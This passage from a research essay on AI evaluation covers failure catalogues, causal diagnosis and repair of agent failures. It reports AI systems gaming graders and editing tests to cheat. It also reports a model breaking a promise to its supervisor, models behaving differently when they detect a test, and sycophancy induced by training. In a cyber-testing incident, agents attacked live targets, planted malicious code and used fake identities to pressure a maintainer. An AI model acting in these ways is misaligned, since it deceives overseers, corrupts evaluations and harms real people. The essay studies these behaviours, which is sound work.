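One small DeepSeek model, for example, had abilities of about 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands only level 2 in the first and level 1 in the second, and the model got 90.5 per cent of the questions right. On a set of olympiad problems with demands of 4 or 5, it got 13.3 per cent right. Both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, so a label such as "reasoning failure" would have hidden the difference between them.

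To predict whether an AI would answer each question correctly, the researchers trained a simple statistical model on the demand ratings and a measure of how easy each question is to guess. They evaluated it by AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a random question the AI got right than to a random question the AI got wrong. A predictor that uses only the AI's average score gives every question the same chance, so its AUROC is 0.5.

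Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) gave detailed results in a preprint with the same title. On new questions from familiar tasks, the scales' average AUROC was 0.84, the same as for a language model trained with much more computation to make the same predictions. On entirely new tasks, the scales reached 0.81 and the language model 0.79. On entirely new benchmarks, the scales fell to 0.75, but the alternatives fell much further. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

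These results are impressive, and they come from harder tests of prediction than MAST has faced. But they don't show whether results from old models can be used to forecast the behaviour of new ones. The researchers trained a separate predictor for each AI model on that model's own answers, then tested it on tasks and benchmarks they had held back. Using this method on a new model would require testing that model first.

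The scales also predict whether a model will fail, but not how. For the Ontario lawyers, an invented citation and a missing case are both wrong answers, but reviewers are far more likely to notice the first. A failure catalogue could still add information about the kinds of errors a model makes, even if the scales are better at predicting the total number.

### Whether ability scores assume causes

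Zhou and colleagues say their method allows "causal explanation and prediction". They argue, for example, that the DeepSeek model's results on GSM8K would barely change if its quantitative ability fell from 4.5 to 3, but would change greatly if it fell to 1. Nobody has tested this by lowering the ability. The claim is based on the pattern of right and wrong answers, and such patterns can predict results without showing what causes them. Researchers could test part of the claim by rewriting questions to need less quantitative reasoning while keeping them just as demanding in other ways. If success rose by the predicted amount, that would be causal evidence.

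The predictor needs only a stable relationship between ratings and success, whatever produces it. But calling the result an ability adds an assumption. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) says measured capabilities should predict performance on unseen examples because of an inherent relationship between a capability and a task. Both treat an ability as something lasting that helps to produce success, which is a causal assumption even though it specifies no mechanism.

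Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators can't avoid assumptions of this kind and should state them. Even a plain average assumes that every question is equally informative and that errors are random. Item response theory, which many standardised tests use, assumes instead that

P(correct) = σ(*aθ* − *b*),

where *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is related to the question's difficulty, *a* is how strongly the answer depends on the ability, and σ converts any number into a probability. Other theories divide ability into separate skills and specify which ones each question needs.

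Jo and Wilson applied four such theories to the same results from seven open models. Average scores and item response theory ranked the models in mostly the same order, but the theories that divided ability into skills could lead to different explanations of why models failed. For example, the models did poorly at recommending films, and under one theory the only possible explanation was a lack of social reasoning. Another theory also allowed for a lack of general knowledge, and under that theory the models scored much higher on social reasoning. A developer who trusted the first theory might therefore train the wrong skill.

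Some evaluators reply that a benchmark only needs to predict what happens in use, such as accidents or satisfied customers. Jo and Wilson accept that such outcomes are the final test, but think an explicit theory makes it clearer what a score predicts. Their experiment supports this claim, but it did not test whether the more elaborate theories predict new cases better than a plain average does.

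The assumption that abilities are stable looks weakest when developers introduce a new kind of model. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis by Krakauer of scores on four benchmarks. A single common factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64 per cent once models that reason at length before answering had arrived. Predictions from the general scales also worsened more for these reasoning models on new benchmarks, where AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for other models.

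### When models recognise a test

Failure rates can also change because a model behaves differently when it detects a test. As described earlier, Anthropic found signs of test awareness on 26 per cent of the problems in one coding benchmark and in under 1 per cent of real conversations. If *r* is the share of cases in which a model recognises a test, its measured failure rate is

*f* = *r f*₁ + (1 − *r*) *f*₂,

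where *f*₁ is its failure rate when it recognises a test and *f*₂ is its rate when it doesn't.

Suppose a model breaks a rule 2 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 26 per cent of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 7.9 per cent, while the rate in real use is close to 10 per cent. If the next model has the same two failure rates but recognises 60 per cent of tests, the measured rate falls to 5.2 per cent. The failure would appear about a third less common in the catalogue, although users would see no improvement.

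The figures of 2 and 10 per cent are invented, and recognising a test might make no difference to many ordinary failures, such as losing track of a conversation. It is most likely to matter for rule-breaking and deception, because a model could have learned that testers penalise them. The evidence on those failures is also weak in other ways. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation, and found none whose results could be confidently extended to real use.

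Uuk and colleagues judged that the evidence leaned slightly against situational awareness, a broader property that includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The strongest study was negative, and two positive ones did not rule out that the models were repeating memorised text. The verdict depended on how strictly they scored the studies. They covered models only up to mid-2025, so their verdict does not contradict Anthropic's later measurements, which compared a model's internal states in tests and in ordinary use.

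### A forecast that would settle the question

Evaluators could check whether failure categories predict how new models behave by forecasting each model's failures before testing it. They would first freeze a catalogue of failure categories, including the definitions, worked examples and software used to apply it, and choose a set of tasks that developers have not seen. When a new generation of models came out, they would use each model's overall score on a separate benchmark to forecast how often each category of failure would occur on the private tasks.

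A simpler forecast would use only overall scores. If new models fail half as often as old ones, it would predict that every failure mode becomes half as common. The catalogue is useful for prediction only if it gives more accurate forecasts than this. In the invented example below, the old model fails 40 per cent of the tasks, and the new model is expected to fail 20 per cent, based on its overall score.

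| Failure mode | Old model | Forecast from overall score | Forecast from catalogue | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect verification | 20% | 10% | 16% | 15% |
| Loss of conversation history | 12% | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Disobeying the task specification | 8% | 4% | 4% | 3% |

The catalogue's forecast is based on how each failure mode changed in earlier generations. Its squared errors add up to 3, compared with 35 for the simple rule.

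One such result would prove little, because ten thousand traces from one model are evidence about only one model. Reynolds makes the same point about benchmark scores. The evaluators would need to test several generations of models from several developers, and should not count models that share most of their training as fully separate cases. They should also relabel old traces, mixed in with the new ones, and record how many failures fit no category, since a catalogue could predict the kinds of failure it lists well and miss every new kind. They should repeat the measurements on records of real use, where models have fewer cues that they are being tested.

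Developers may also fix a failure because the catalogue drew attention to it. A forecast that the failure would recur would then be wrong because the catalogue had helped to fix it. To allow for this, evaluators could keep some failure modes confidential until they had scored the forecasts.

A third forecast could come from people who have a causal theory and are told what changed in training. Before GPT-5.5 came out, someone who blamed ChatGPT's goblins on the Nerdy personality would have predicted that the goblins would disappear with it, but someone who knew about the reward, and that GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone removed it, would have predicted that they would stay. If the catalogue did as well as the causal theory even when developers had changed their training methods, description would be enough for forecasting. If the catalogue did no better than the overall score, evaluators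 would have to justify it by showing that it helps developers repair failures.

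## Whether naming a failure helps to repair it

A catalogue of failures that is a poor basis for forecasting would still be worth keeping if it helped developers fix those failures. Software engineers built a classification for this purpose decades before there were AI agents to repair.

### A precedent from software

In 1992 Ram Chillarege and colleagues at IBM published Orthogonal Defect Classification, a scheme for sorting bugs found during software development. The programmer who fixes a bug classifies it by what the fix had to change. A variable with the wrong initial value is an "assignment" defect, a missing input check is a "checking" defect, and a missing capability that requires a design change is a "function" defect. "Orthogonal" means that the types do not overlap, so each bug has only one.

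Chillarege and colleagues chose defect types that would each point to a stage of development. Assignment defects usually come from coding, and function defects from design. Function defects should become rarer as a product approaches release, so if testers keep finding them late, managers have reason to inspect the design again. They can see this by counting labels, without anyone reconstructing the history of each bug.

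The scheme helps to prevent later bugs but does little for a newly labelled one, which already has a fix. Managers can also test its causal claim, since better design reviews should reduce the number of function defects. MAST's "system design issues" label likewise places the cause in a stage of development, but the annotators assigned it from traces, before anyone had found a fix that worked.

### Symptoms and causes in agent software

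In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied 385 faults drawn from 13,602 closed bug reports and accepted code changes in 40 open-source projects. These records show how developers settled each problem. The researchers found 34 types of fault and classified symptoms and root causes separately, with 12 categories of each. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0 per cent) and changes in other software that the agent relied on (21.9 per cent).

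They then looked for symptoms and causes that tend to occur together. One standard measure of such a link, called confidence, is a conditional probability:

confidence(symptom → cause) = P(cause | symptom).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of the 385 faults share a symptom and 24 of those 40 come from mismatched data formats, which gives a confidence of 60 per cent. Mismatched formats cause 28 per cent of all faults, so the symptom roughly doubles the chance that a developer who checks the formats first will find the problem there.

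Shah and colleagues caution that these links do not establish causality. A developer can still use them to decide where to look first, and then confirm the cause by reading the code. The evidence that this helps is indirect. In a survey of 145 practitioners, the fault types scored an average of 3.97 out of 5 for relevance, which shows that developers recognise the types but not that the types help them fix faults faster.

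Many of these faults are also in ordinary code around the model. When the model itself makes a poor decision, developers have no faulty line of code to find and have to work from the trace.

### What "root cause" means in a trace

Researchers who study traces often use "root cause" to mean an early step. *Aegis* (2025) looks for the first subtask that the agent failed to complete. *PIVOT* (2026) looks for the earliest decision at which another choice would plausibly have led to success. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first failure from which the agent could not recover.

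Barke and colleagues collected 170 failed runs, including customer-service conversations, cloud maintenance and web research. Annotators marked every failure in each run and then chose the critical one. Three people separately labelled 30 runs, and the average agreement between pairs of annotators was a kappa of 0.89.

In one run, a web-browsing agent could not open some documents at step 3, and an earlier dataset had marked that step as the failure. But the agent in charge recovered by handing the work to an agent that specialised in files. The run failed at step 33, when the file agent tried to read a file that did not exist. Someone who repaired only step 3 would have fixed a problem that the system had already worked around.

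Finding the right step still does not explain why the model made up a file name. The cause could be an instruction, a training example or something else from before the run began. A trace also shows only that the agent did not recover in that run, not that it "could not recover", which is a claim about what would have happened otherwise.

Barke and colleagues also built a tool that finds the critical step automatically. It writes checks for each run, such as whether the number of T-shirts an agent reported matches the number in the shop's data, and passes any violations to a language model for diagnosis. On customer-service tasks, it chose the annotated step in 43 per cent of runs, compared with 30 per cent for the same language model without the checks. On cloud maintenance, where runs are short, the figures were 83 and 80 per cent. A third of the customer-service failures happened because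 the agent lacked information and did not ask for it. That label suggests an obvious repair, but in one set of tests the tool labelled none of these failures correctly.

### Changing one step and running again

A replay can test whether a step mattered. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, simulated the back office of an online shop, where small models handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. They chose 62 runs with failures that kept recurring and gave each one to 13 larger models. Each larger model picked one step and proposed a different action. The researchers restored the exact situation before that step, substituted the new action and let the original agent continue, five times over. They then did the same with the agent's original action:

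causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

They subtracted the second rate because agents sometimes recover by luck. When they restarted failed runs at a random step and changed nothing, 27.7 per cent of the continuations succeeded. Without the subtraction, they would have credited the diagnosis with those successes too.

Grok 4.7 had the best result, 51.3 percentage points, though the differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably. At least one model repaired 57 of the 62 failures, so most failures had at least one step where a single change could help.

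In one run, the agent failed only because its email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts, compared with one with its original email. Two other models went back nine steps and made the agent look up an order, which raised its successes from none to three. Another model changed the amount of a refund, and successes fell from three to none. At least two steps therefore made a difference, so calling one of them the root cause is partly a matter of choice.

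Canale and Soulis also scored the models by how often they chose the same step as most of the other models. GPT-6 Astra came first on this measure but eighth on repair, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.43. Noise may explain some of the mismatch, since the repair scores were close together. Even so, a high agreement score is weak evidence that a model can repair the failure.

Replay does not always show whether a hypothesis about what went wrong is correct. In *DoVer*, Ma et al. (2026) used a similar method on other tasks. Their interventions turned 18 to 28 per cent of failed runs into successes, but confirmed or refuted only 30 to 60 per cent of the hypotheses.

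### Labels compared with blind retries

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing labels directly. They ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks and collected 536 failures. From MAST they derived four symptoms: breaking a rule of the task, repeating work without progress, leaving an error unresolved, and acting against one's own plan. When an automated judge detected one of these symptoms, the system went back to the step where it appeared and continued with an instruction matched to that symptom. An agent repeating itself, for example, had to choose an action that made progress.

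| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again without guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
| Ask the system to reflect on its failed answer, then start again | 3 | 4.29% |
| Have a critic review the failed answer, then start again | 3 | 3.73% |
| Go back to a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Go back to the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Go back to a step with a symptom, with a matching instruction | 1 | 20.15% |

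This is good evidence that descriptions can guide repair without anyone needing to know why the model made its mistakes. Vague feedback from reflection and criticism worked no better than starting again.

The successful method supplied both a label and a place to intervene, so the experiment does not show how much the label contributed. The researchers could test this by returning to the same steps with only a general warning that something had gone wrong. If that repaired nearly 20 per cent of the failures, the benefit would have come from knowing where to intervene.

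They also found that success after a retry can be misleading. When they repeated 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. In one case, a system had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve and could not get the data. On a retry it gave the correct answer, 30 per cent, but its response said that it had relied on general historical patterns. The benchmark counted this as a repair.

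*AgentDebug* describes a fuller diagnosis, which sorts errors by whether they involve memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. The method looks for the error that caused the others and sends the agent a correction. It was 17 per cent more accurate than the best alternative at finding the step where that error occurred, and 24 per cent more accurate at getting the whole diagnosis right. With its feedback, task success rose by 26 per cent in relative terms, which would take an agent that completed 50 per cent of its tasks to 63 per cent.

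These results also combine the effects of the label, the location and the advice. The earlier experiment in which a coding agent did better with MAST's categories than with free-text reflection comes closer to testing the label alone.

Most of these methods repair one run at a time, but a developer usually wants to prevent failures in future runs. A label can help if it groups failures that one change would fix. *ProbeAgent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that analyses data but never exports the spreadsheet, and that queries a database but never saves the result. In both tasks the agent finishes the computation without delivering it, so one new instruction might prevent both failures. But if the failures have different causes, they may need different fixes, as the hallucinations in the earlier example did.

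### Repair without diagnosis

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to both diagnose and repair simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes, three outside signals and three measurable traits. They gave each organism one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent could run about 30 experiments, raising, lowering or blocking genes and observing the traits. It had to name the fault before proposing a treatment, so it could not infer the diagnosis from a treatment that had worked.

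The table gives average scores on 20 organisms of medium difficulty.

| | Correct diagnosis | Traits restored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |
| Simple program that blocks each gene once | 10% | 70% |
| No treatment | – | 15% |

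All seven models scored higher on treatment than on diagnosis, although GPT-4o's treatments worked no better than leaving the organism alone. The simple program restored 70 per cent of the traits, more than three of the language models did, even though it identified almost nothing about the fault. Methodical trial and error can be enough when experiments are easy to run and many treatments work.

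The agents could treat organisms they had misdiagnosed because genes affect one another. If a stuck gene raises a trait, lowering another gene further down the chain can return the trait to normal without fixing the stuck gene.

Lack of evidence does not explain most of the wrong diagnoses. Of the 60 organisms in the full study, 43 had a rival explanation that some experiment could rule out. Agents ran at least one such experiment in 91 per cent of their attempts on these organisms, but diagnosed only 30 per cent correctly. One agent ran three experiments that all counted against its favoured gene, ran 14 more, and still blamed that gene, although its treatment worked.

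Gogleva and colleagues then gave the models complete records of experiments to interpret. When the records included the results expected from each possible fault, the models chose the right fault 88 to 100 per cent of the time. When the models had to work out the expected results themselves, they chose correctly 51 to 74 per cent of the time. They were better at comparing evidence with a causal theory than at working out what the theory implied.

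Supporters of description can cite the treatments that worked, but critics can reply that a treatment that only compensates for a fault may stop working when conditions change. Suppose a fault raises a trait by 3 units and the treatment lowers it by 3. If a change in diet makes the fault raise the trait by 5, the trait will be 2 units too high, and if the fault disappears, it will be 3 units too low. Correcting the fault itself would avoid both problems. The scores in the table would look the same for either kind of treatment, because both return the traits to normal. Similarly, the effect of OpenAI's retiring the Nerdy personality did not carry over to GPT-5.5.

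### Repairs that suit one model and not another

Even a repair confirmed by replay may depend on the model that carries it out. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) took failed runs by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated household tasks and tested possible one-step repairs with both that model and the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The small model's success rate was 25 percentage points lower when repairs were chosen by what worked for the larger model than when they were chosen by its own results. In one run, the best repair for both models was going to the fridge, but it worked best at the first step for the small model and 20 steps later for the larger one, which needed no help at the start.

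They also trained new versions of the small model on repairs that had worked. The old model lost 55 to 60 points when its repairs were chosen by what worked for a new version. Developers who replace a model need to do the reverse, using what worked for the old version to choose repairs for the new one. In that direction the loss was only 2 to 5 points, but the new versions had less to gain, because the best choice beat a random one by only 10 to 17 points. Liao and Liang recommend recording the model and version that carried out each repair.

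### Incidents seen from outside

All these researchers could examine what the system did, and most could run it again. People outside the company that built a system usually can't do either. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, relies largely on news reports, which describe the effects on people but rarely what happened in the software.

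In 2022 Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor proposed a way to infer likely causes from these reports. They record the system's goal, which is nearly always public; the methods it uses, which outsiders can often work out; and the technical cause of the failure, which usually takes expert judgement to identify. They list known causes separately from potential ones. If police arrest the wrong person because of a face-recognition match, for example, an expert might list a blurred photograph and unrepresentative training data as potential causes. Developers of similar systems could then check for both. But outsiders cannot rerun the match with a sharper photograph, so they cannot tell which cause was responsible or which repair would have prevented the arrest.

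Investigators can diagnose a failure much better when they have access to the system's data. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found from the car's data that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and each time it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crossing. Labelling the accident "failure to detect a pedestrian" might have led engineers to improve the sensors, even though the sensors had worked.

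### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares repairs guided by labels, by a causal diagnosis and by neither, on equal budgets and with a retest on new systems. To do so, researchers could give three groups of developers the same failing agent and the same budget. One group would receive the traces, another would also receive a label for each failure, and the third would receive the results of replays that showed which changes made a difference. Each group would make lasting changes to the agent, which the researchers would then test on new tasks and with a newer model.

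The budget has to be equal because diagnosis costs money that could pay for more attempts. In the experiment by Luan and colleagues, three blind retries repaired 6.90 per cent of failures. If every retry had the same independent chance of success, *q*, then

1 − (1 − *q*)³ = 0.069,

which makes *q* about 2.4 per cent. At that rate, nine or ten retries would repair as many failures as one attempt with a label. In practice it would probably take more, because some tasks are much harder than others and the easy ones succeed first. Blind retries also need something to recognise a correct answer. A benchmark has an answer key, but a company whose agent is issuing refunds may not know which attempt to accept.

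Causal diagnosis itself takes time and money. Barke and colleagues report that annotators spent about 22 minutes on each run. The cheaper version of their automated method cost $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for a language model that read the trace without the extra checks. Replays also require running the agent several more times for each change someone wants to test.

The retest on a newer model may be the hardest part, because the old failures can disappear before anyone tries the repairs. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect new failures from a stronger agent, it repeatedly failed only three of their refund tasks in 210 attempts. When they replayed those three tasks, the agent completed them most of the time without any repair. Researchers would need to prepare harder tasks of the same kind in advance, so that the newer model still fails often enough to show whether the old repairs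 help.

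## Whether causes can be found without looking inside the model

Canale and Soulis replayed failed runs with one action changed and learned which actions mattered without examining the model. Epidemiologists likewise worked out how AIDS spread before anyone had identified the virus. A causal theory can describe changes made outside the model, so researchers can change a model's input, the text it learns from or the rewards that shape it, and observe its behaviour. If they can learn enough this way, evaluators who want to find causes need not wait for interpretability.

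### Predicting errors from the training task

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of a text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a model trained this way should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on problems where probability is irrelevant. They also expected it to do better when the task is common in training text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable.

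One of their tests used a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding method is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words. It also did better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

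McCoy and colleagues chose the messages themselves, so their evidence is stronger than the correlation Razeghi and colleagues found between common numbers and correct arithmetic. It is still imperfect, because an odd sentence may differ from an ordinary one in other ways, such as how the model splits it into tokens.

In 2024 the same team tested o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable. The predicted pattern had therefore persisted despite a change in training methods, though the model made far fewer errors. But o1-preview is now an old model, and a current agent can write a short program that decodes any message equally well.

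The "reversal curse" is a narrower prediction from training. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. To test whether this only reflected what people write about celebrities, the researchers trained other models on invented facts, always in one order, such as a made-up person followed by the piece of music they had composed. When asked who had composed the piece, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

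A year later, Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta greatly reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text. They found a cause and a fix without looking inside a model. Newer models can often avoid the problem by looking a fact up, because even 2023 models could reverse a fact given in the prompt. The original examples are also poor tests now, because articles about the reversal curse state those facts in both directions.

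### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make two arguments about false answers, one of them statistical. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one birthday from others. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has learned the text's statistics well should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen only once indicates how many the model has not seen often enough to learn. The proof does not depend on how the model works inside, but it applies to models before developers train them to answer questions. A model can always avoid such errors by declining to answer.

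Their other argument explains why models don't decline more often. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p*, so even a wild guess beats abstaining. If a wrong answer instead costs *c* points, the expected score of guessing is

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only when *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure, and with *c* = 3, only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. A guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.3 points under the usual rule and −0.4 points when *c* = 1.

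OpenAI's published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much the rule matters. The last three rows below apply different penalties to those results.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
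| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

Under the usual rule, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) per wrong answer would reverse the order. With a penalty of one point, even GPT-5-thinking-mini guesses so much that it would score below zero, which is worse than never answering.

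This arithmetic shows that guessing raises scores, but not that models guess because of scoring rules. The two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to abstain. A better test is to train copies of one model under different rules. *TruthRL* (2025) did this, giving one copy one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining and minus one for a wrong answer. That copy made fewer false statements than one trained with a simple right-or-wrong reward, which supports the claim that training rewards can lead models to guess. Kalai and colleagues also believe that leaderboards lead developers to build models that guess, but that claim is about developers and needs separate evidence.

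Interpretability researchers have studied what happens inside a model when it makes up an answer, but neither argument relies on their findings.

### Changing rewards and training data

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

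A polemical essay, *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, blames the flattery on the ratings without qualification. OpenAI was more cautious, because the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including newer data and better use of ChatGPT's memory. Withdrawing the update undid all of these changes at once, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery but doesn't show which change was responsible. To find that out, OpenAI would have had to train several versions, each with one change left out, and its account doesn't describe such a comparison.

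Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, ran a much cleaner experiment on a very small model. They trained copies of it on arithmetic questions with four options and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with somebody's suggested answer, and how often the suggestion was right varied between copies. After training, the researchers tested whether each copy's answer changed when they replaced one wrong suggestion with another.

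Copies whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. Training had almost no lasting effect on this behaviour when the suggestions were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or when there were none. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than chance, so the models apparently learned to agree only when agreeing increased their reward. A developer who inspected the reward would have found nothing wrong, because agreement was not part of it.

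To track such side effects during training, Soubki and colleagues use the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can judge from the response alone, it is

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*),

where *T* is the average level of the trait, *s* is how strongly a given response shows it, and *ω* is the probability of that response after a training update divided by its probability before. Suppose half of a model's responses agree with the user, and an update makes those responses 1.2 times as likely and all others 0.8 times as likely. The share that agree rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and the covariance is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

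The equation matched the measured changes closely, but it follows from the definitions of its terms, so the match mainly shows that the samples were large enough. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for changes between two points in training, not to forecast them. Their evidence about what causes sycophancy comes from varying the accuracy of the suggestions.

It is harder to predict how far the effects of a training change will spread. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two experiments. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, such as encouraging a bored user to try expired medicines. In a control version, the users in the training examples said they wanted insecure code for a computer security class, and the harmful advice did not appear.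 The harmful advice therefore depended on the apparent reason for writing the code, not on the code alone.

In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. It learned to cheat on graded tasks, but it still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. It helped only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. In both experiments a change in training caused bad behaviour, but the behaviour spread almost everywhere in one and stayed with graded tasks in the other. The experiments used different models, tasks and training methods, so comparing them cannot show which difference determined how far the behaviour spread.

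Good behaviour can spread too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model partly on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Scores on health benchmarks rose even when the training included no health or science data.

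### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model may behave well because its developers want it to, or because it expects a grader to reward it. When graders reward what developers want, nobody can tell which is the cause by watching the model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two causes by changing what models believed.

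They did not simply state the new belief in a prompt, because a model might disbelieve it or recognise the question as a test. Instead, they trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what different people and systems wanted. One copy of a model learned that graders preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies could not just imitate them. The measure was

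*R*(graders want *f*, users want the opposite) − *R*(users want *f*, graders want the opposite),

where *R* is how often the model uses style *f*. A positive result means that the model sides with graders.

The pairing solved a problem that had spoiled the team's earlier attempts. When the documents covered only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it, so a model might have adopted the graders' style to please users. Giving users the opposite preference rules out this kind of indirect route, as Woodward's conditions on interventions require.

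Højmark and colleagues tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party correctly. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards graders on three of four tests. They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the influence of graders' preferences grew during training. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed much less.

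They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership.

| Snapshot of o3 | Graders reward finishing the task | Graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
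| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference within each row is strong causal evidence, because the two copies differed only in the documents they were given. Comparing the rows gives weaker evidence that reinforcement learning made the model care more about graders, because the comparison comes from a single training run and a later snapshot might have absorbed the documents better. The researchers examined that explanation and several others but found none that accounted for the results.

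Two models provide some support. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. With this extra training, the average gap in favour of graders on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Because this compares models with and without the extra training, it comes closer to an intervention on training itself.

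In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when some agents attacked targets on the live internet that were not part of the test. The institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts. According to *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer into approving it.

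One innocent explanation is that the agents thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. In October the institute reported on replays of the scenario in which it changed one fact at a time. When it told Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. These results count against two possible causes: that nobody had told the model who the target was, and that it could not recognise the harm.

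But a model may not believe what it is told, which is why Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of prompts. If Mythos 5 took the sentence about a real person as part of the exercise, the replay changed the prompt but not the model's belief. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower rate may reflect better conduct, greater suspicion or both.

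### Studying how training produces behaviour

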